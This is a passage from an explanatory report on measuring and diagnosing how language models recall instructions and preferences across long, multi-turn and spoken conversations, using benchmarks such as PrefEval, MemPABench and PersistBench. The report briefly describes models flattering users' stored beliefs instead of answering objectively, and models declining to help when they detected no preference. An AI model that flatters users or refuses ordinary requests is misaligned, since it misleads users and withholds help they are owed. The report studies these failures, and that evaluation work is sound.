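| GPT-6 Astra | 77.66 | 91.27 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.17 | 81.91 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.75 | 88.11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.50 | 86.55 | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 74.53 | 83.14 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 72.66 | 80.89 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.62 | 85.34 | 7 |
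| Kimi K3 | 71.97 | 84.15 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.7 | 71.93 | 79.41 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 70.84 | 83.33 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 70.52 | 78.92 | 18 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 69.71 | 79.26 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.58 | 89.05 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 68.89 | 81.42 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 66.24 | 83.09 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.29 | 86.79 | 4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 56.05 | 71.63 | 20 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.23 | 72.69 | 19 |

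The two rankings correlate at only about 0.5. Needs often went unmet even when the task succeeded. In coding, 43.8% of the scored conversations that produced a working program left at least one need partly or wholly unmet.

GPT-6 Luna did most of the grading, and GPT models took six of the top seven places on needs, with Luna fourth. This could be another case of a judge favouring its own family, but there is some evidence against a general bias. On health tasks, which a language model probably also graded, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had the two lowest scores of all 20 models. A milder preference on needs remains possible, and gaps such as Luna's 0.07-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 are too small to be meaningful.

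The needs scores also don't cover exactly the same cases for every model, because the simulated users didn't always express the same needs. An evaluator comparing two models on recall should use only the conversations that were valid for both and report how many this excludes.

### Keeping constraints and noticing a changed goal

In TurnFlow, nine models tracked explicit constraints very well but often failed when the conversation had moved away from a sensible plan.

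| Challenge | What the model must do | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful constraints | Keep several requirements up to date despite distractions | 87–96% | 92% |
| Constraint collision | Combine constraints from different turns | 49–79% | 57% |
| Preference override | Put a firm rule ahead of a preference | 48–73% | 57% |
| Goal shift | Return to an unresolved decision before working out details | 11–54% | 25% |
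| Scope creep | Notice that the request has outgrown the user's means | 10–44% | 25% |

In one scope-creep scenario, a beginner wants a simple inventory tracker in Excel. Over several turns, the user asks to add barcode scanning, links to a payment system, live updates across several shops, and demand forecasts, then requests a timeline to build it all in a couple of months. The model acknowledged how complex the project had become but still wrote the timeline, so it failed.

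OAI-5.5, apparently GPT-5.5, had the best score on stateful constraints (96%), so it would look almost perfect on a recall test with simple standing instructions. But it passed only 12% of the goal-shift scenarios, where it remembered the earlier requests but failed to question the latest one in light of them.

Chen and colleagues wrote the criteria for when a model should refuse or redirect a request, but some users might prefer to get the timeline with a warning. When people checked 100 scenarios, 87 met all three of the study's validity standards. Flawed scenarios may therefore explain some failures, but not average pass rates of 25%.

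The multi-turn format contributed to the failures. When models received all the user's information in a single message, they passed a substantial share of the scenarios they had consistently failed over several turns.

### Recall in spoken conversations

In spoken conversations, a model can also fail because it didn't recognize the words correctly. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 452 conversations of three to eight turns, recorded by 47 people. As in the text version, every model receives the same history and writes or speaks only the last reply.

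Each conversation has a rubric of about four items, and a reply passes only if it meets all of them. This makes the score much stricter than the average share of items met. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at launch, met 82.5% of the items but passed only 54.7% of the conversations.

As of October 2026, the best score for written replies on Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard was 60.40% ± 4.49, from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Salesforce's Launa Omni 1 and Gemini 4 Argon were less than two points behind. The best model that answered in speech, OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, scored 48.45% ± 4.59. These intervals are about the right width for 452 independent conversations, but each speaker recorded almost ten conversations on average. A correlation of 0.1 between conversations from the same speaker would widen an interval of ±4.6 to about ±6.3.

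Some tests depend on sounds instead of words. For example, the model might hear heavy rain in the first turn and later have to suggest an outfit. Models met 36.5% fewer rubric items on such tasks than on ordinary memory tasks. Gosai and colleagues think the models often failed to recognise the sound, so these results shouldn't count as a measure of forgetting. Asking about the sound straight away, in a separate copy of the conversation, would help distinguish failed recognition from forgetting.

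Instructions that applied only under a certain condition, such as after the user said a particular phrase, were harder for every model than ones that always applied. An evaluator should report results for the two kinds separately.

The number of turns made no clear difference, but the length of the user's audio did for some abilities. The average pass rate for self-coherence (not contradicting earlier replies without good reason) fell from 33.3% with up to a minute of audio to 20.0% with three to five minutes. Memory for what the user had said declined less. Instruction retention held steady or improved, probably because the prewritten replies gave the model examples to copy. Evaluators testing speech should therefore record the distance in seconds as well as turns.

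Gosai and colleagues also replaced the human recordings with synthetic speech. Models that replied in text scored 7.5% higher in relative terms, and gained most on tasks where speakers corrected themselves, as in "four yuccas, hmm no six". A spoken recall test with a simulated user may therefore be slightly too easy for these models.

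## Finding out why a model failed to recall

A recall rate shows how often a model fails but not why, and different causes need different repairs. A better model won't help if the chat app deleted the instruction before the recall turn, and a bigger memory won't help if the model had the instruction in its input but gave its usual answer anyway.

### Six causes and a test for each

Suppose the pharmacist from the earlier example asks for a timetable and gets one that runs from morning to evening, although she wanted every timetable in reverse. This failure has six likely causes.

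| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The app cut the instruction from the conversation | Search the exact text the model received on the recall turn | The instruction is missing |
| The memory system never stored it | Read the store after the session in which she gave it | No entry contains it |
| The system stored it but didn't retrieve it | Compare the store with the text the model received | The store contains it, but the text doesn't |
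| The model received it but didn't use it | Rerun the recall turn with a general reminder, then with the instruction repeated beside the request | The model passes with one or the other |
| The model's habits overrode it | Repeat the instruction beside the request, and also run the conversation without the instruction | The model gives the same wrong answer both times |
| The model followed an outdated version | Rerun the conversation with the old version removed | The model now passes |

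Each rerun that tests a change needs to be compared with reruns of the unchanged conversation. If a model passes a recall turn 40% of the time, it will pass about 40% of unchanged reruns of a conversation it failed. A reminder that raises the pass rate to 45% has therefore helped very little.

Evaluators testing a commercial product from outside usually can't read the memory store or the model's input. The closest substitute is to ask about the instruction directly in a separate copy of the conversation. If the product uses a memory store, though, this direct question may retrieve different entries than the original test question.

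### PrefEval's reminder experiment

PrefEval's scores are out of date because it tested models from 2024, but its reminder experiment still shows how to interpret this kind of test. Zhao and colleagues had a user state a preference at the start of a conversation and later ask for restaurants on a trip. In one version, they added a sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preference, without saying what it was. The table shows the share of answers that followed the preference, first without the reminder and then with it.

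| Model | After 10 turns (about 3,000 tokens) | After 300 turns (about 103,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% → 91% | 9% → 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% → 98% | 14% → 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% → 45% | 2% → 2% |

After 10 turns, Gemini could find and apply the preference, but it rarely did so unprompted. An evaluator who saw only the 7% figure might have concluded that the model had forgotten it.

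After 300 turns the reminder no longer helped Gemini. The conversation still fitted in its context window, so truncation is unlikely. The model probably couldn't pick out one sentence from so much text. Repeating the preference beside the question, in the same long conversation, would test that explanation. (The fall from 9% to 5% means nothing in itself. With about 50 cases per topic, it amounts to two conversations.)

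With a reminder, OpenAI's o1-preview did as well after 300 turns as after 10, so it could still retrieve the preference at that distance. It failed because it didn't do so without being reminded. Zhao and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair because o1-preview reasons before it answers.

Other results in the study suggest that models often had difficulty finding the preference. With six other models, the researchers used a search program to pick the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question and repeat them in the prompt. This worked better than any other method for most of those models. In a multiple-choice version with four options, one model that was given a reminder still chose correctly in 74% of cases after 103,000 tokens, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

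### Four kinds of wrong answer

The wording of a failed reply also gives clues to why the model failed. PrefEval sorts failures into four types using a judge's answers to four yes-or-no questions about each reply. The examples are invented and concern a user who dislikes jazz and asks what to do in New Orleans.

| Error type | Breaks the preference? | Mentions a preference? | Invents one? | Helpful? | Example |
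|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-unaware | Yes | No | – | Yes | Recommends a jazz club without comment |
| Hallucination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Since you love jazz, try this club" |
| Inconsistency | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | "You don't like jazz, so try this jazz club" |
| Unhelpful | No | Either | – | No | "I don't know your tastes, so I can't say" |

An inconsistent reply rules out the first three of the six listed causes, because the model has just repeated the preference. A preference-unaware reply rules out almost none of them, because the instruction may have been missing from the input, or the model may have had it and ignored it.

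After 10 turns without a reminder, most failures were of the unaware type. Reminders and similar prompts reduced these failures but also produced inconsistent replies, invented preferences and refusals. Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer because it detected no information about the user's tastes.

A reply that breaks the preference and is also unhelpful fits none of the four error types, so PrefEval counts it as a success. Anyone who reuses the scheme should add a fifth type for that case.

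### Stating the rule and breaking it

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a rule to follow throughout the conversation, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and continued on the same subject without repeating the rule. They then split the conversation into two copies, asking the model to restate the rule in one and giving it the next ordinary task in the other.

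In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule it had just broken. The published percentages correspond to 70 of 79 failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 47 of the 79, but the other six models could also state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures.

This is good evidence that the rule was still in the input, but weaker evidence about what happened during the task, because asking about the rule directs the model to it. A reply that follows the rule but answers the request incompletely also fails on the main score, so some of the 79 may not involve a broken rule.

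*Know It, Act on It* uses the same pairing of questions for preferences from earlier sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the 16 systems, acted on about two thirds of the preferences it could state.

The researchers then looked for the point of failure in Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations and searches them later. In 722 cases, the system could state the user's preference but didn't act on it. The researchers reran each case with the original passage of conversation added to the prompt. If the system still failed, they added the bare preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". They counted a case as a retrieval failure if it passed with the passage, a comprehension failure if it passed only with the bare preference, and an application failure if it never passed.

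| Type of failure | Preference stated outright (273 cases) | Mentioned in passing (168 cases) | Left to be inferred (281 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% | 30.7% |
| Comprehension | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| Application | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% | 16.2% |

A test will therefore mostly find retrieval failures if its target instructions are plainly stated preferences, and comprehension failures if they are passing remarks. The comprehension figures are probably too high, though, because a bare sentence about an allergy also works as a reminder. It would lead a model that had understood the passage but missed its relevance to the right answer. The answering model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and old, and a stronger one might understand more of the passages.

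### When the instruction never reaches the model

Besides dropping old turns, a memory product can lose the instruction when it writes its store or when it searches it.

Memory systems lose more information during writing as the history gets longer. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) joined several chat sessions into longer, more mixed histories. As they added sessions, Mem0 stored fewer entries and less text, and its answers got worse. Much of the evidence needed to answer the questions was partly or wholly missing from the store. Cai and colleagues promote a rival system that keeps the original conversation, but anyone can repeat this check by reading the store.

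*MemFail* (2026) contains an example of a failed search. A user says that Amara writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. Later the user asks whether she would write one from a distant resort. The memory store contains enough information to answer, but the search returns only that she writes "during certain visits to places". The model answers "Maybe", which is reasonable given what it received.

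*We Are What We Remember* (2026) divides failures by whether the stored memory reached the model's final input, which an evaluator can check with a text search and some reading. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses a language model to sort the failures instead. Its "retrieval failure" category covers both memories that were never stored and memories that the search ranked too low, so the evaluator still has to read the store to tell which happened.

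Studies disagree about whether failures occur more often during retrieval or after it. Xiang and colleagues found that 61–62% of the errors of three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the right memory. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), failed retrieval is the largest category even for strong systems, although unused memories make up a growing share as systems improve. Results also vary between systems in the same study. On tasks where a memory conflicts with other evidence, Xiang and colleagues traced about 74% of A-Mem's failures to the steps after retrieval, but about 96% of LightMem's to retrieval itself. A published breakdown for one system therefore doesn't reliably predict where another will fail.

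### MemPABench

MemPABench, the October 2026 benchmark for personal assistants, lets researchers compare several of these causes in one experiment. Each of its four simulated users has 14 work preferences and 14 private-life preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as whether it should ask before acting. Each user has 99 sessions over four months. The assistant can learn from the user's reactions in 94 of them, and the other five are scripted events in which something goes wrong and the user changes one preference.

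A short session then tests each preference. The assistant has to choose a setting openly, by calling a tool, before it acts. Its only access to the earlier conversations is through its memory system. Li and colleagues ran four memory systems with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and added two controls, one with no memory and one that told the assistant the right setting. The figures are averages over the four models.

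| Memory | Right setting | Right in both contexts | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple search of old messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Memory file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the right setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random guessing gives 45.2% in the first column. The three systems that search for memories were therefore no better than having no memory.

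To find out why, the researchers looked at what the assistant had received before it chose. With the three search systems, it had received a usable preference in only 7 of 334 cases. The searches mostly returned the content of earlier sessions, such as which task the assistant had done and for whom. The researchers also read the stores in two cases and found that all three systems had stored the preference, though two cases are too few to show that storage usually worked. In one of these cases, the user had objected to a reminder the assistant sent without being asked. Simple search returned the reminder but not the objection, and the assistant again chose to act without being asked.

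A language model condenses old turns into the memory file, which the assistant reads in full every time. The file contained a usable preference in 60 of 111 cases. Failed retrieval can't explain the other 51, because nothing has to be retrieved. Human annotators found that the users' reactions conveyed the preference in 99.3% of a sample, so the summaries probably left it out.

Missing preferences don't explain all of the memory file's errors either. If the assistant chose correctly 99% of the time when it had a usable preference and 49.6% of the time when it didn't, its score would be:

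(60/111) × 99.0 + (51/111) × 49.6 = 76.3%

The actual figure is 59.2%. This is a rough calculation from a small sample, but the 17-point gap suggests that the assistant often had a relevant preference and still chose wrongly.

### When habits win

The control that told the assistant the right setting is a test for habits. The assistants almost always chose the setting they were told, but they didn't always follow it. A judge rated how well each reply and its actions matched the setting, and a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as a pass. For five settings, only 60% of the correct choices led to a pass, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings.

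Three of the five require the assistant to say less, by hiding its reasoning, being terse, or offering few alternatives. The other two concern how it asks for missing information. In one case HY4-Preview chose to hide its reasoning but then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

Telling the assistant the setting raised correct choices for these five from 33% with no memory to 96%, but passing replies rose only from 24% to 59%. Better memory can't fix the remaining failures, because the assistant had already been told the setting. These five would make poor target instructions, since a failure would be weak evidence of a memory problem.

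The run without memory shows what the model does by default. If the model gives the same wrong answer with and without the instruction, this default behavior is a likely cause. If the answers differ, the model may lack the relevant knowledge, as Grok did about which flowers are poisonous to cats.

### Following an outdated version

A model can also act on an instruction that the user has replaced, or on a change that the user only considered. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 414 tasks to separate these cases. In one, a user working out the cost of four bags suggests two instead, then either accepts or rejects the idea. The right answer is $150 if the user accepts and $300 if not.

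Averaged over eight models, accuracy was 8.1 percentage points lower after a rejected change than in the same conversation without the suggestion, and 5.6 points lower after an accepted one. Part of this drop comes from the extra turns, since two harmless clarifying questions in the same place lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The remaining drop is 3.6 points for the rejected change and 1.1 for the accepted one.

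Among tasks that a model solved without the suggestion but failed with it, 59.6% of the wrong answers contained the rejected version. After an accepted change, 31.0% contained the old version. Many models apparently treated anything the user had mentioned as still in force.

Accuracy also fell by 5.7 to 7.5 points when the task, the suggested change and the decision were all in one message, so this mistake doesn't require a long conversation. A failure after a change of mind is therefore not necessarily a failure of memory. A one-message version of the test will show how much of the failure remains when the model has no earlier messages to remember.

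Repeated changes lower accuracy further. After the user rejected four suggestions, accuracy was 20.8 points lower than in the uninterrupted conversation, compared with 8.1 points lower after four rounds of clarification. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also reports that models lose up to about 30% of their single-message accuracy when users change what they want.

In MemPABench, the assistant was right both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases with the memory file, compared with 11.2% without it. Even with the file, it failed to track about three out of four changes.

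### Using a preference where it doesn't belong

A model can score well on a recall test by applying every remembered preference to everything. MemPABench can detect this because 18 of its 56 user-attribute pairs have different settings for work and private life, and the assistant must get both right to pass. With the memory file, the assistant did worse on this measure than with no memory (14.4% against 21.8%), although it did better overall. In 26.9% of these pairs, the assistant applied the right setting for one context to the other.

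For example, one user asked the assistant in a private session to deal with one task at a time. The memory file recorded this as a general rule. At work, the same user wanted the assistant to organize several topics together, but three of the four models would only handle one at a time in every run.

*PersistBench* tests for this failure on a larger scale. It puts 4 to 16 facts about a user into the prompt, followed by a question that most or all of them shouldn't affect. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% when irrelevant facts from another part of the user's life could distort the answer, and about 97% when the facts included beliefs that the model might flatter instead of answering objectively. Failure rates with irrelevant facts ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

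These failure rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies was bad. However, a control supports their explanation. Swapping the stored facts for those from other cases cut failures from irrelevant facts by a factor of 2 to 12, so the particular facts caused most of these failures.

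*PersistBench* also includes 100 questions for which the model should use the memory. GPT-4o rarely used irrelevant facts (a 13% failure rate), but it failed 53% of the questions that needed memory, so it may have been ignoring its memory altogether. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, with failure rates of 18% and 2%.

The researchers made retrieval stricter by raising the similarity score a stored fact needed before it was passed to the model. Failures from irrelevant facts fell from 50% to 0%, but failures on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. An evaluator who fixes a low recall rate should therefore also test a request where the preference doesn't apply, because the fix may make the model use irrelevant facts.

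### Do instructions weaken as a conversation grows?

In 2025, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* drew attention to this question by comparing tasks given in one message with the same tasks revealed over several messages. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the tasks were spread out. The models' best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled.

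Two other versions of the experiment work like the reminder test. In one, the user repeats all the requirements in a final message. In the other, every message repeats everything said so far.

| How the model receives the requirements | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One message, as a list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One at a time, all repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
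| One at a time, with everything so far repeated each turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Repeating all the requirements in a final message recovers only about half of the loss (55% for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-4o mini). That message contains the complete task, so forgotten requirements can't explain the other half. The study's explanation is that models guess at missing details early, give a full answer too soon, and then rely on it.

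*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* attributes the failure to the conversation instead. The simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption, so a model could easily take their silence for approval. On this view, guessing early is a sensible strategy for a model trained to be helpful. The paper proposes using a second model to rewrite the user's scattered messages as one clear instruction, and reports that this recovers much of the lost performance.

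In these simulations the user has revealed everything by the end, so missing information is a weak part of the argument that a larger model can't help. The point about uncorrected guesses is stronger and fits the repetition results. A template for a recall test can avoid the problem by stating the complete target instruction in one message.

The loss persists in newer models, but it depends heavily on the task. Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including some from 2026, and measured 91.7% accuracy for one message and 55.4% over several turns. On programming tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 98% to 95%, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 96% to 93%. On database queries, five very different models all scored between 42% and 43% over several turns. Something in the set-up, rather than the models' memory, could have kept these scores so close together and limited them.

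These studies test whether a model can assemble a task from pieces. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a recall test. It took instructions from real conversations, such as avoiding all pronouns, and checked whether 11 models still followed them over 50 turns. With one instruction, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by at most 12%. When the user added instructions one by one, up to three, accuracy fell by an average of 63%.

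When the user replaced the instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to its starting level, even late in the conversation. The age of the instruction therefore seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. Length may matter too, because accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start.

Truncation may explain some of the decline. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, and the instruction would have been among the first things dropped. A replacement would also restore accuracy in that case. Truncation probably doesn't explain the decline of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose window should have had room for all 50 turns.

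Not every test shows a decline. In Zhu and Yuan's conversations, average success was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10 points between those turns, while most of the other models hardly changed. Twelve turns is short compared with 50, and the two studies share no models. Their results don't provide a single rate of decline that applies to other models, so evaluators have to measure the rate in each test.

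### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first. For each failed recall turn:

1. **Check the test.** *MemAudit* (2026) asks whether the task gave the model any reason to use the target information and whether the simulated user ever revealed it. If either answer is no, fix the template and exclude the case.
2. **Search the model's input.** If the instruction is missing from a single chat, the app cut it. With a memory product, read the store. If there is no entry, the system never stored the instruction, and if there is one, it failed to retrieve it.
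3. **Look for an old version in the answer.** If there is one, remove the old version from the conversation and rerun it. A pass means that the model was following outdated information.
4. **Add a general reminder.** A pass means that the model could find and use the instruction but didn't do so unprompted.
5. **Repeat the instruction beside the request.** A pass here, after a failure in step 4, means that the model couldn't find the instruction at that distance or didn't understand how the user had put it.
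6. **Remove the instruction altogether.** If the wrong answer stays the same, the model's habits probably overrode the instruction. If it changes, the model tried to follow the instruction and lacked the knowledge or skill.

Steps 3 to 6 each need several reruns, plus the same number with nothing changed. That is too much work for every failure in a large test, but a random sample of about 30 failures from each model is usually enough to reveal the main cause.

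## Revising the templates after each round

Turns where the AI fails to recall an instruction often point to problems the templates weren't written to test. The evaluator can write better templates for the next round, but every change makes the new scores harder to compare with the old ones.

### CoReflect's revision loop

CoReflect begins with rubrics written by a person and templates that the planner writes without any feedback. After each round, the reflective analyzer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, starts a revision:

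1. Split the rated conversations into a high-rated and a low-rated group, and draw the same number from each. Keep only the judge's reasons for its ratings.
2. Group the reasons by similarity of meaning. Some groups describe failures, such as drifting away from a style, and others describe good habits, such as asking for clarification.
3. Write a lesson for each group that describes the behaviour and states what the judge should reward or penalise.
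4. Use the lessons to update the rubrics, including the definitions, the descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5, and the evidence the judge should look for.
5. Give the lessons to the planner, which writes new templates aimed at the same behaviours.

For a memory test, it is better to start by sorting the recall turns by pass and fail and reading the replies. One failed recall turn barely lowers a rating, and the judge may not mention it when explaining the rating.

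The size of a group also doesn't show how common a problem is. If one conversation in ten is low-rated, drawing half the sample from that group makes its problems look five times as common as they are.

The loop can rewrite the six rubrics, but their names are fixed, so it can't add a seventh to cover the nut allergy, however many rounds it runs.

### The table that disappeared

Li and colleagues illustrate the loop with an apparent failure to follow a standing instruction. A user asks the model to put intermediate variables and results in a standard table. The model does so at first, but in a later turn it writes them in ordinary sentences, though the content is still correct.

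The analyzer found similar lapses in many other scenarios, so it changed the Output Structure Fit rubric. The rubric had covered the general quality of the formatting, and a well-organised paragraph could have earned full marks. The new version assesses whether the format matches the user's preferences and the structure established earlier in the conversation.

Under the new wording, the AI could also lose points for a sensible change of format. A user who wants results in a table may not want one in reply to "Why did the second value fall?" A single missing table may still lower the score by only one point.

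An evaluator could turn this case into a recall test by having the user ask in turn 1 for the results of every calculation to be put in a table. In a later turn, the user would request another calculation without mentioning the format, and the judge would check whether the results are in a table. The control without the instruction is essential because many models put numbers in tables without being asked.

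### What three rounds changed

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between the seven models' mean ratings (standard deviation) | 0.062 | 0.128 | 0.194 |
| Average variance of one model's ratings across conversations | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Rank correlation between subsets of the conversations | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Mean rating of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.78 | 4.85 | 4.81 |
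| Mean rating of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.33 |
| Mean rating of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.60 | 4.46 | 4.25 |

The spread tripled, but each model's ratings varied about as much between conversations as before. Much of the increase came from the two Claude models in the table. Without them, the spread in round 3 would be about 0.10.

The gap between the best and worst models widened mostly for reasons that have little to do with memory. It grew from 0.45 to 1.54 points on Functional Task Progression and from 0.09 to 0.25 on Sustained Style Adherence.

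The order of the models hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in every round, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last. In round 1, the other four were within 0.01 points of each other, which is less than the standard error of a single mean:

√(0.145 / 953) = 0.012

Different subsets would rank those four differently. The wider gaps were likely to raise the rank correlation even if the ratings had not become more accurate, so the rise to 0.92 adds little to the evidence from the spread.

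### A wider spread and a better test

A test can't rank models if they all get the same score, but a revision can easily spread out the scores without making the test any better at measuring memory. For example, if turn 4 of the photosynthesis lesson asked about an obscure enzyme, models that knew less biochemistry would score lower.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Evaluators check this partly by comparing the results with those of other tests. A valid recall rate should correlate more strongly with scores on another memory test than with scores on a biology quiz. It should also drop when the evaluator removes the target instruction.

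The spread between models may have grown by design. A table caption in the CoReflect paper describes spread and stability as the criteria for accepting rubric updates, so the loop may have kept updates because they widened the spread.

The improved agreement with human raters (kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.59) is better evidence, because a rule that merely separates models wouldn't necessarily bring the judge closer to people. The gain was largest for Output Structure Fit, where kappa rose from 0.34 to 0.57, so the revision that followed the table case probably made that rubric clearer. But the people and the judge used the same revised rubrics in each round, so they could agree perfectly on a rubric that measures the wrong thing. Most of the gain in agreement also came between rounds 1 and 2, while the spread grew just as much between rounds 2 and 3.

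An evaluator can guard against changes that work only for the conversations that inspired them. *SkillCoach* (2026), which revises rubrics for judging how AI agents use written skills, tests each proposed change on up to five recorded runs withheld from the model that proposed it. It stops after three rejections in a row or after six rounds, whichever comes first.

### Why scores from different rounds aren't comparable

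Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell 0.35 points between rounds 1 and 3, although the model was the same. The drop came from stricter rubrics, changes in the conversations, or both.

When scores drop after a revision to both the templates and the rubrics, an evaluator can compare the two effects by rating the old conversations with the new rubrics and the new conversations with the old rubrics. If the old conversations score lower under the new rubrics, the rubrics account for at least part of the drop.

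Replacing the judge causes the same problem even if the rubrics and conversations stay the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading the same 20 essays caught four of the five shifts in the study.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of cases before using it. If its scores all differ from the old judge's by about the same amount, a correction is enough. If it ranks the cases differently, the evaluator has to rescore the old replies. If it can't separate good replies from bad ones, the evaluator shouldn't use it.

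### Choosing conversations because models fail them

Keeping only the conversations that models fail can lower scores without making the test harder. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing any recall turn. If an evaluator runs each conversation once and keeps only the failures, the model's score on the remaining set is 0%. When the evaluator runs that set again, the score returns to about 80%, because the model had failed those conversations by chance.

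In MultiChallenge, a simulated user tried to make one of six models fail, and the program discarded any conversation that reached the turn limit without a failure. People edited the remaining conversations and kept only those that at least three of the six models failed. The models were o1-preview, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B.

If the scores count the same replies that were used to select the conversations, at most three of the six models can pass any conversation, so their average score can't exceed 50%, however good the models are. The actual average was 23.4%, far enough below that limit to show that the conversations were difficult for these models.

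Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is biased against the six models. They add on the leaderboard page that comparing other models with these six may not be strictly fair.

The size of such a bias depends on how many models take part in the selection. Justin Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured it on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Taking part lowered a model's score by 4.07 points when eight models were used to select the tasks, and by 0.39 points when 96 were used. The drop times the number of models stayed between about 32 and 38, so with six models each would lose roughly 5 to 6 points. With eight models, the drop shrank to 1.24 points when the scores came from replies to a prompt format that had not been used in the selection.

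These figures may not carry over from programming to conversation. A penalty of that size could reverse a close ranking on MultiChallenge, but it couldn't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18-point lead over the best open model in the paper's later comparison. That lead would probably be larger without the bias.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues expect comparisons among later models to be fair. Justin Li found a small exception on BigCodeBench. When half of an eight-model panel came from one model line, models from that line outside the panel lost 0.66 points. In MultiChallenge, two of the six models came from OpenAI and no other company had more than one, so any effect on newer models is probably small.

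Selecting the cases that models fail can also fill a test with ambiguous ones. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered older language tests by removing items that were easy for a given model. Human annotators disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining items, and the ranking of models changed with the model used as the filter. Such a filter could keep the original photosynthesis lesson because its request for an equation is ambiguous.

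An evaluator can reduce the bias by using one group of models to choose the conversations and scoring a different group on them. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) splits the models this way, according to the company or group that owns them. Filtering on the control without the target instruction, as HorizonBench does, is also safer because it selects preferences that are hard to guess, not conversations in which models happened to forget.

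### Starting from real failures

For Hy-MultiTurn (July 2026), reviewers read users' anonymized failed conversations with a large Chinese chatbot and sorted the recurring causes of failure into six types. Ye and colleagues then wrote new conversations for each type, so the benchmark contains no users' messages.

| Failure type | What goes wrong | Best model's score, with partial credit | Tasks kept |
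|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | The model misses a detail the user mentioned early and in passing | 71.2% | 34 of 64 |
| Precise execution | It breaks some of the many rules that have built up | 87.4% | 35 of 100 |
| Constraint synthesis | It uses an outdated value or fails to recalculate another | 90.0% | 35 of 50 |
| Object localization | It picks the wrong items from a group of similar ones | 95.2% | 35 of 85 |
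| Action suppression | It acts before the agreed conditions are met | 64.8% | 35 of 341 |
| Reference resolution | It takes "it" to mean something recent instead of something much earlier | 78.0% | 35 of 700 |

To check whether the six types covered enough problems, the researchers sampled 2,000 conversations they had not used to define the types. After removing duplicates and damaged records, they labeled 1,875 with the help of a language model. Of these, 1,354 (72.2%) contained a substantial problem, and 643 of those problems (47.5%) matched one of the six types. Most of the other problems, such as invented facts, failed tools and cut-off replies, were unrelated to keeping track of a conversation.

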